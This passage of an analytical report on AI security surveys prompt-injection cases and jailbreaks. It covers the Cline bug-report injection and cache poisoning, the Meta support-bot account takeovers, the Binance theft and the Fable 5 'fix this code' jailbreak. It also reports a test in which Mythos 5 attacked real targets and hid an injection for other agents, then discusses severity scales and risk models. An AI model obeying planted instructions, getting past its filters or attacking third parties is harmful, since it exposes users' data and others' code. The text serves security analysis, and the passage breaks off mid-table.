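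The genuine injections included pranks, helpful notes for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away, one of which led agents to a page that never finished loading. A small number tried to steal data, and several tried to delete the files of anyone using an AI assistant. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work, and judged that most of the authors were experimenting or playing pranks. It found no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

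Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the number of cases, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google interprets the increase as growing interest among attackers and expects attacks to become more frequent and more skilful. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* goes further and describes the open web as slowly filling up with traps for agents, though the pace is hard to judge without the totals.

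Both searches were also bound to miss the attacks most likely to work, because they relied on well-known phrases, and the injections that succeeded in attack tests mostly read like ordinary material for the task. A careful attacker would write that kind of text and would probably email it to a chosen victim, where no survey of public web pages could find it. Google also left most social media for a later study. The surveys are therefore decent evidence that crude, public injection was still mostly amateurish in early 2026, but they provide little evidence about targeted attacks.

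### Attacks that reached real victims

The clearest case of 2026 involved Cline, an AI coding tool. Its developers used Claude Code to sort the bug reports that anyone could file on their public project page. Each report's title went straight into the model's prompt, and the agent could run commands. Adnan Khan found that an attacker could write a title that made the agent install the attacker's own package.

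That agent couldn't access the passwords for publishing new versions of Cline, but it shared a cache (files stored to save time) with the nightly job that could. The attacker's package could fill the cache with junk until the system threw out the old files, then leave altered ones that would steal the passwords when the nightly job loaded them. Khan reported this privately, but Cline was slow to respond, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered version of the tool. According to Willison, that version installed the OpenClaw assistant on users' machines but did nothing more dangerous.

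The harm was mild, but it affected people who had only installed an update and had never used the agent that read the bug reports. The case also shows that judging an agent only by its own permissions can understate the risk. Cline's developers had kept the important passwords away from this agent, but an ordinary weakness elsewhere in the system exposed them anyway.

In another confirmed case, the Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's September report used injection to get API keys out of an AI company's testing system. He at least gained something he could use. Both attackers targeted automated systems that handled code, not a private user's mailbox.

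Hackers also took over high-profile Instagram accounts in 2026 by asking Meta's AI support bot to link a new email address to them. The bot could carry out the whole account recovery process. Willison thinks this hardly qualifies as prompt injection, and it doesn't fit the indirect kind, since the attackers typed the requests themselves. Changing an address was a normal task for the bot, but it did this for people who didn't own the accounts. Because the requests were ordinary, a filter for hostile text would have had almost nothing to detect.

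AI agents have also attempted injections on their own. In a July 2026 test, Britain's AI Security Institute gave models internet access and turned off their hacking safeguards, and some attacked real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into somebody's open-source project. As part of that attempt, it hid an injection aimed at other people's coding agents in a bug report. The institute knows of no real harm, but an attacker with such a model wouldn't need to think of injection himself.

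### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group. If the thieves used prompt injection, this would be by far the most expensive injection known, so how they used the exchange's AI tool matters.

Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) draws on Binance's incident report. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets was looking for an AI coding tool and installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned his role and his colleagues' names. In September, they approached a different engineer with a fake job offer. He downloaded the interview's coding assignment onto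 a work computer, and it contained malware that Binance's security software didn't recognise.

On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two more engineers' computers. One held a token for deploying software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used that access and stolen credentials to run a script that reached the transaction-signing service and gave them partial control over one of Binance's wallets. Binance and its partners had frozen about $2.85 billion of the money by early November, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), and Binance covered its users' losses.

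Binance's own phrase for the AI part is "compromised internal AI tooling". Reporters have been more specific. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, calls the tool "hijacked", and ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* mentions a flaw in it. But Binance did not specify what the tool was or how the attackers used it, as Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* notes. (The $9 billion is in Australian dollars.)

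The known facts fit several explanations. The attackers may have planted text that the tool read while working for the other two engineers, which would be prompt injection. They may have altered the tool's software, or exploited an ordinary bug in it. Or they may have used the tool as the engineer whose computer they controlled, and made requests he was allowed to make. This last explanation seems at least as likely as injection, because the attackers could already act as an employee and would not have needed to trick the tool. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, which would make sense in any of these cases.

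Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the new element in the theft was the victim's AI rather than the attacker's. He told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that every other step was familiar, including the poisoned installer, the fake recruiter and the reused passwords, and that "none of it required a model". He thinks few people have asked what intruders can do with a company's internal AI tools. Whether or not anyone injected instructions, an internal assistant with access to many employees' machines is useful to whoever controls one of those machines.

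Nobody outside the investigation knows how much the tool contributed. The attackers had been inside one computer since September and might have reached the others without the tool, in which case it saved them time. If they couldn't have, the whole $6.34 billion theft depended on it. That amount is about seven times what Americans reported losing to AI-enabled fraud in 2025, so classifying this one case differently could reverse a comparison of losses from injection and misuse. For now, the theft doesn't belong in a count of injection losses.

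The tool's records could settle the matter if they show who was logged in, what the tool had read and which actions followed. Binance has hired Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to review its security, according to iProUP's *Binance alerta por los hackeos con IA*. Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026) reports that the outside audits had no completion date as of 3 December.

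### Why known losses are so few

Disclosed flaws would outnumber known losses even if attacks were fairly common. A researcher needs only a test account and some time to report a flaw, and often earns a bounty or publicity for it. Radware's account of ZombieAgent, for example, ends by inviting readers to try its protection for agents. A loss becomes public only if an attack works, the victim notices, an investigator traces it to an agent and someone is willing to publish the finding. When disclosure works properly, the company fixes the flaw before anyone exploits it, so the flaw goes on record without a loss.

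Attacks may also be rare because criminals have methods that already work, and so have little reason to experiment on email assistants. In 2026, hackers stole a record $8.7 billion in cryptocurrency in 325 incidents, according to figures from the analysis firm TRM Labs in Forbes' *Hakeri tokom ove godine ukrali 8,7 milijardi dolara u kriptovalutama* (2026). Of the 100 thefts TRM has attributed to North Korea since 2022, only 13 exploited flaws in code, and those brought in about 1% of the money. The largest sums came from breaking into the systems that approve transactions, often by fooling the people who run them, for example with fake job interviews.

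Injection may also fail more often than the many disclosures suggest. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his OpenClaw assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to extract a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Irarrázaval had given the assistant explicit rules against acting on emails, and many attempts were presumably amateurish. Willison was impressed but still wouldn't use such an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

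Another possibility is that too few people had given agents enough access to make them worth attacking. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when Radware published its report, but ZombieAgent's email attack worked only on those who had linked their email accounts. An attacker gains nothing by sending hostile emails to people who don't use an agent to read their mail. This explanation is probably getting weaker, at least for programmers. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026, so many more agents now run commands without asking first.

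Some thefts have probably gone unnoticed because, according to Radware, companies' existing security tools can't detect data leaving from OpenAI's servers. A victim whose password leaks this way may not find out until someone uses it months later, and will have no reason to suspect her assistant. People also miss dangerous actions they are asked to approve. When Anthropic paid 1,053 developers to work with Claude Code and replaced one of its permission requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% refused.

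But unnoticed theft can't fully explain why victims haven't complained. People notice when $5,000 disappears or an agent deletes their files, and if injections regularly did such things, some victims would have complained by now. The lack of complaints suggests that successful attacks of this kind have been rare, either because few people try them or because few agents can pay or delete without approval. It is much weaker evidence about quiet data leaks, which could be rare or common.

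Rehberger warns against treating the lack of a disaster as proof of safety. He borrows the phrase "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the Challenger space shuttle, whose managers got used to ignoring a danger because earlier flights had survived it. Willison predicted that in 2026 coding agents would have a disaster like Challenger's. He wrote in May that it hadn't happened, and in August that he hoped he was wrong.

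Better counts would help separate these explanations. Email providers could publish the share of incoming messages that contain instructions for agents, which would show how often attackers try. Agent providers could publish how many users have linked their email and how many allow actions without approval. If attacks rose along with those numbers, low use would explain much of why there were few attacks earlier. If use grew tenfold and attacks did not increase, attackers probably prefer other methods.

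Researchers would need a trap to detect thefts that go unnoticed. They could set up mailboxes for invented people, have agents handle the mail, and leave passwords in the mailboxes that nobody has an honest reason to use. Any attempt to log in with one would reveal a theft. An identical set of mailboxes without agents would show how many thefts happen anyway. The experiment would need a large number of mailboxes. If 10,000 mailboxes with agents went a year without a theft, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 thefts a year for a product with 100 million linked mailboxes. The experiment would also miss attackers who choose their victims, because they would have no reason to target invented people.

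Providers' records cover real users, including the ones attackers would want to target. Once a researcher has reported a flaw, the provider knows what an attack looks like and can search for earlier ones. A ZombieAgent attack would have left long runs of requests to addresses that differed by one character. If OpenAI searched its records from before the fix and found no such requests, that would be good evidence that nobody had used the method, provided it had kept the records long enough.

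## The Fable 5 recall: a dispute over how serious a jailbreak was

In June 2026 a jailbreak led the American government to restrict one of the most capable AI models on the market. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, this was the first time export controls had applied to an AI model. The dispute that followed was mostly about how much the jailbreak let attackers do beyond what they could already do with the tools they had.

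### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations doing defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added its strictest filters yet.

These filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter should reach only the harmless requests inside the margin. Security workers found the filter so sensitive that it became a joke on launch day, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

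Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past it. The security expert Katie Moussouris read their paper at Anthropic's request and describes their method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its output by hand, in several steps, into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

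Kahn points out in *‘Fix this code’* (2026) that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where a program is weak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House by phone. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

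The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter.

### The government's argument

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the administration's AI czar, gave the administration's account on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the post. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the guardrails separating Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that Anthropic could hardly call a way of getting at those abilities minor, since it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

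This argument has some merit. Anthropic's case for selling Fable 5 to the public depended on the safeguards, and a simple change of wording got past them within days. Even if that gap was harmless, officials had reason to wonder whether there were others. They also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. CNAS reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken it, so the government may have known of jailbreaks beyond those in Amazon's paper.

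The White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a Semafor report that Tom's Hardware cites. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was correct, the problem was stolen or leaked access to Mythos, which a better filter on Fable would not fix.

Whether Anthropic "refused to fix" the flaw depends partly on whether there was one. Anthropic said publicly that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Amodei also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Both are consistent with Sacks's account, but also with Anthropic thinking the request was unreasonable.

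### The case that it was minor

Anthropic repeated Amazon's work with other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried on the single exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

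Moussouris went further and denied that it was a bypass. Defenders routinely find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and she called this the most valuable thing a model can do for them. She thought no developer could remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing code. She has helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws and set up the Pentagon's first bug bounty, so her view carries weight, though Anthropic chose her as its reviewer. An unnamed official dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", which doesn't address her argument.

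She is probably right that the work was defensive. It was still a jailbreak, even if it did almost no harm, because the researchers reworded a request that Fable 5's safeguards had blocked and got much the same result.

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The letter argued that Fable provided no unique uplift, since other models had been finding flaws and writing working exploits since the previous year. But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper. The signatures are therefore good evidence of what professionals could already do with other models, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak.

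The letter also described Mythos-class models as good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable could have had much weaker safeguards if the letter was right, but if Anthropic was, the safeguards mattered a great deal and a jailbreak that got past them more fully would have been serious.

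### What the bypass added

Anthropic compared what the bypass got Fable 5 to do with what an attacker could already do using available tools, and found roughly no difference. Sacks was worried about the gap between what an attacker could already do and what the same model can do with no safeguards, which Anthropic itself described as large. They could both be right about their own comparison, and the open question was whether the bypass could get Fable 5 to do anything close to what it can do without safeguards.

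Amazon's choice of code makes it hard to tell whether the bypass could give an attacker anything he couldn't get elsewhere. Some of the flaws were already public, so models may have seen them in training, and weaker models could find the planted ones too. A better test would use the bypass on code whose flaws the weaker models miss. If Fable 5 found and repaired those flaws, an attacker could learn something from it that the weaker models couldn't provide.

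Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes show only that other models could match Amazon's results. Anthropic also says its filters are meant to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. That seems hard to enforce, because a request to fix a file looks the same whether the flaw is obvious or obscure, so the filter may have to be applied to the answer.

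Finding a flaw is also only an early step toward an attack. Mythos worried people because it could link several flaws together and carry out an attack by itself, and Kahn notes that the bypass, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock this ability. Axios' sources said Amazon was mainly concerned about "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw can be exploited. Defenders write these to check how urgently a flaw needs repair, but attackers can build on them.

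Another jailbreak of Fable 5 sounds more worrying. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for the model, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute took hours to build a jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend it to long agent tasks. CNAS doesn't say how many kinds of request the jailbreak worked on. Anthropic maintained on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, so it presumably considered this one narrower.

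On the published evidence, Anthropic had the stronger case about Amazon's finding. The government did not restrict other companies' models that could do the same work, which makes sense only if it feared that the bypass could unlock more than the researchers had shown. A short suspension to test for that might have been reasonable. Shutting down both models for more than two weeks was a heavy response to what the researchers had demonstrated, and it also took a strong tool away from defenders. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) eventually tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

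### What the new filter costs

The new filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says the remaining cases may produce some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't published how much more often, and users had already found the first version too restrictive, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes.

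Even a small increase in wrongly blocked requests could affect a lot of people. Suppose developers send Fable 5 ten million harmless coding requests a day. If the filter wrongly blocks one more request in every hundred, that is 100,000 more blocked requests a day. These requests go to Opus 4.8 instead, so users still get an answer, but from a weaker model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Fable 5 switched its writer to Opus 4.8 while he was using it to look for research on jailbreaks.

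Opus 4.8, the replacement, is also one of the models that reproduced Amazon's results, so an attacker whose request the new filter blocks may still be able to use it to find the same flaws. For the code Amazon tested, the filter makes the service somewhat less useful and adds almost no security. It is worth having only if the same technique would have let Fable 5 find flaws that Opus 4.8 misses, and the published tests don't show whether it would.

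That summer, the research group FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models as a whole by trying to make the models help with chemical, biological or hacking attacks, and measured how much a reliable jailbreak would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while jailbreaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI ran the test after the new filter was in place, so the results can't show whether the old one would have worked as well.

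### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of any agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks, written with partners that included Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four factors determine the level:

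- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The top score is for expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if much of the output is wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out what works.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero.
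- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for instance when there is no quick fix, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

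Under that rule, the Amazon jailbreak's rating would have depended on its capability gain. The technique is now public and simply worded, so it would get the highest score for discoverability. But if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was only informational. An official who thought the bypass could reach Mythos-level hacking would score the gain high and arrive at a very different level. The scale wouldn't have settled the argument in June, but it would have made clear that the two sides needed to test the bypass on harder code.

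The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

The baseline for Fable 5 has moved quickly too. By September, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos at building complete attacks on Google's Chrome browser, with 50 successes in 410 runs compared with 56 for Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. A jailbreak that gave an attacker all of Mythos's skill at this task would have been a large gain in June but a small one three months later, so the score would drop even though attackers had become more dangerous.

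Comparing each model with all the others could also excuse every company. If three closed models can do the same harmful thing when jailbroken, each developer can cite the other two to score its own jailbreak at zero, although fixing all three would deny attackers the ability. This wasn't a problem in the Amazon case, because anyone could download Kimi K2.7, but it might be one for an ability that no open model has.

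### What became of the proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, released a very similar system. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* notes the resemblance but could not confirm whether Anthropic had helped write the Forum's system. The system scores four factors from 0 to 3. Capability gain again matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. A gain of 3 means the jailbroken model attacks about as well as one with no safeguards. A gain of 0 means the jailbreak offers nothing new, but the Forum still expects developers to handle it through their normal processes.

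CNAS had proposed its own factors in June for CAISI and the National Security Agency to apply. The factors in the three systems are mostly the same.

| What the factor measures | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | capability gain | capability gain | unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works on | breadth | capability scope | universality |
| How little work an attack takes | ease of weaponisation | ease of deployment | – |
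| How easily others can get it | discoverability | ease of discovery | diffusion |
| Whether it lasts through long agent tasks | – | – | depth |

CNAS's "depth" is a useful addition now that agents can carry out attacks. A jailbreak that gets one answer and then stops working helps an attacker much less than one that lasts through a night of unattended hacking, though a well-designed score for ease of deployment would capture some of that difference.

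None of the three is yet an agreed standard. The Forum is taking comments on its first version until 21 December and advises against relying on it until then. Resilient Cyber doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it grades, and would prefer that a body such as OWASP maintain it. That worry seems justified because the most important score depends on a comparison that the developer is usually first to run. Outsiders can at least check some of the findings. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, from AI Frontiers, describes the reporting programme that Anthropic opened for Fable 5. The programme doesn't pay researchers, but it lets them tell other affected companies and publish once the timing is agreed.

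### How software flaws are scored

Software flaws, including injection flaws, have a much older scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether the attack requires an account or the victim's help, and what the attacker can then read, change or shut down. For ZombieAgent, the attack that leaked mail through ChatGPT, a scorer would note that the attacker only had to send an email, the victim had to ask for help with their inbox, and the attack exposed private data.

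The jailbreak scales first subtract what the attacker could have done anyway, and can stop there if nothing is left. CVSS doesn't make that subtraction, so a flaw that exposes a mailbox gets the same score whether or not the attacker could have tricked the owner into giving up her password. Amazon's jailbreak would score zero by Anthropic's measurements, while a rarely used injection flaw could get a high CVSS score because of the data within reach. Comparing the two scores directly would make injection look worse partly because of how the scales work.

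To compare them fairly, a scorer would have to subtract the baseline from both or from neither. Subtracting it is better for deciding which flaw to fix, because a fix removes only the added risk. Total harm is closer to what victims experience, but it includes harm that would happen without the attack.

Security teams have also learned from CVSS not to rely on severity alone. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score works about as well as choosing at random. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now considers whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and how exposed the system is. Another system estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw within 30 days. A similar estimate for prompt injection would need records of real attacks, which are scarce.

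Resilient Cyber wants jailbreak scores to include the data a model can reach and the actions it can take, because a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers. Microsoft similarly judges an incident by consequences such as unauthorised access, according to Kumari in *Explained*. These criteria make sense when the attacker is using somebody else's agent, as in prompt injection, but they matter less when someone jailbreaks Fable 5 from their own account.

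OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a scale that could cover both cases and had reached version 0.8 by the summer. It covers AI flaws in general, starting with the risks of agents. Resilient Cyber's writer, a founding member of the project, thinks well of it but expects that most organisations won't adjust a general score for their own systems, since most never did so with CVSS. A company that skips this step could give an injection flaw the same priority in an agent that reads restaurant reviews as in one that pays the company's invoices.

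## Putting both risks on one scale: models, forecasts and surveys

Severity scores describe one jailbreak or one flaw at a time. To compare misuse and prompt injection as a whole, one can estimate the expected loss from each, meaning its average cost per year. A simple version multiplies four inputs:

- Misuse = would-be attackers × share who get help from AI × uplift in success × loss per success
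- Injection = agent users × planted instructions each user meets per year × success rate × loss per success

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people each attempt one attack a year. Half of them get useful help from a model, the help raises their chance of success by 10 percentage points, and each success costs the victim $50,000. AI then adds 500 successful attacks and $25 million in losses. If open-weight models already give attackers 90% of that help, closed models add only $2.5 million, the most that perfect safeguards on them could prevent.

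Suppose 10 million people use agents that can reach their accounts. Each user encounters an average of 0.01 planted instructions a year, 1% of those instructions work, and each success costs $2,000. That makes 1,000 successful injections and $2 million in losses a year. If each user encountered an average of one planted instruction a year instead, 100,000 would succeed and losses would be $200 million.

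### Which inputs reverse the ranking

| Assumptions | Misuse | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | $25 million | $2 million |
| Open-weight models already give 90% of the help | $2.5 million | $2 million |
| Every user meets one planted instruction a year | $25 million | $200 million |
| Every user meets one, but only 0.1% work | $25 million | $20 million |

With the starting numbers, injection overtakes misuse once there is one planted instruction a year for every eight users. If we count only what closed models add to misuse, the threshold drops to one a year for every 80 users. Nobody has published the real number of planted instructions per user. The success rate is also very uncertain, since rates in attack tests ranged from a fraction of 1% to 75%.

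The larger injection figure implies 100,000 successful injections a year. If each one caused a financial loss, we would expect more confirmed victims. Unnoticed data leaks could be that common, but the loss from each one is hard to estimate.

The misuse formula counts only the attacks that AI adds, while the injection formula counts every successful attack. If half the victims of injection would have lost the money to an ordinary scam anyway, injection would add only half the loss that the formula gives.

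The misuse formula also has a gap, because it holds the number of attackers fixed. Suppose AI makes attacks look easy enough to draw in another 2,000 people, and 20% of them succeed. They would add 400 successful attacks and $20 million in damage, nearly doubling the total.

The total also shows little about who bears the losses. Even $200 million averages only $20 a year per agent user, and a user can avoid that risk by giving the agent less access. The victims of the 500 extra misuse attacks lose $50,000 each and may never have used AI.

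### When one event outweighs the rest

An average does not distinguish many small losses from one enormous one. Suppose misuse also raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by 1 in 10,000. That adds an average of ten deaths a year. If a life is valued at a round $10 million, the added cost is $100 million a year, four times the cost of all the ordinary attacks in the example. Yet there is a 99% chance that a century would pass without such an attack, so records of past losses would almost certainly contain no sign of this risk. If the true increase were 1 in 1,000, the cost would be $1 billion a year, and nobody could tell the difference from experience.

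Some rules therefore set thresholds for single events instead of yearly averages. California's SB 53 covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The developer xAI uses a similar limit of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

Injection losses can also occur all at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which sorts AI threats by whether insurers cover them, lists many companies' dependence on a few model providers as a separate risk. A single flaw in a popular agent could hit most of its users in the same week. Losses that average $200 million a year might then be zero for nine years and $2 billion in the tenth. For agents that handle mail and payments, though, the worst case is mostly lost money and privacy.

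*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the best-known estimate of the risk of deadly misuse. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the baseline at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if models reached several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of practical problems.

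That rise of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more deaths a year on average. At $10 million per life, that is $12 billion, 60 times the larger injection figure in the invented example. If the experts are even roughly right, no plausible number of hijacked mailboxes would outweigh that loss. But their estimate covers help from any model, including open-weight ones, so only part of the $12 billion could depend on jailbreaks.

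The experts may also be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares some forecasts with the result of the Active Site laboratory trial, in which AI helped novices much less than forecasters had expected. It reports that superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closer than the biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028, and their answers moved closer together.

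They also thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of an outbreak would only double. This would make sense if, for example, novices accounted for a quarter of the risk, because multiplying that quarter by five and leaving the rest unchanged would double the total. Putting a fivefold laboratory uplift straight into the misuse formula would give a much higher answer.

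Forecasts of AI's abilities can also be too low, as Britain's AI Security Institute found with its hardest test network.

### Models of AI-aided cyberattack

Researchers have tried to estimate the inputs one by one for hacking. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a model's test score covers only part of one input. Attackers also have to want the tool, which depends on whether it saves money, lets them attack more people, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it brings in.

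Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as an example. Models write good phishing emails, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another count of phishing fell suddenly when a provider of free web addresses closed. They infer that writing the emails was probably never what limited scammers. They also cite an argument that some scammers write clumsy emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. In either case, the uplift would be close to zero even if a model wrote perfect emails.

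Lukošiūtė and Swanda then tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 neutrally worded technical questions that an attacker might ask an assistant. The models answered at least 90% of them and got between 33% and 55% right. They rated the risk as moderate because the help sped up known techniques for people who already had some skill. They warned that a more accurate open-weight model without safety training, or one that automated whole stages of an attack, would change their view. Both now exist, so the rating is out of date. The method still works, but it doesn't produce a dollar figure that could be compared with one for prompt injection.

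*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk in dollars. It presents nine models, built for the non-profit SaferAI, of attacks ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. An attacker has to get through every step, such as getting in, running code and moving between machines, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each one.

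The team first used past attacks to estimate what each input would be if attackers had no AI. Nine security experts then estimated how the inputs would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular hacking tasks. The experts did this for only one scenario, ransomware against a small company, which alone required 50 estimates from each of them. For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts. A computer then drew thousands of combinations of values from the resulting ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

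With the best AI of October 2025, losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The falls in the other two are probably not real. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder capable attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline. Excluding a few very large losses lowers the average even if the typical attack stays the same.

On the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. The humans' range was also so skewed that the average loss was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes. Errors in the inputs multiply, so if all four are twice as high as they should be, the answer is 16 times too high. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and publish them mainly so that experts can see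 where they disagree.

All nine models assume that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities, whether through a jailbreak or a modified open-weight model. They therefore estimate misuse as a whole and can't show how much of it is due to jailbreaks.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, come closer to separating the two, because they estimate the harm from one model under different kinds of access. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide it among ten types of attack. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. A model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 20% more attempts, 12% of which succeed, for another $19.2 billion. Adding up all ten types gives these totals:

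| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
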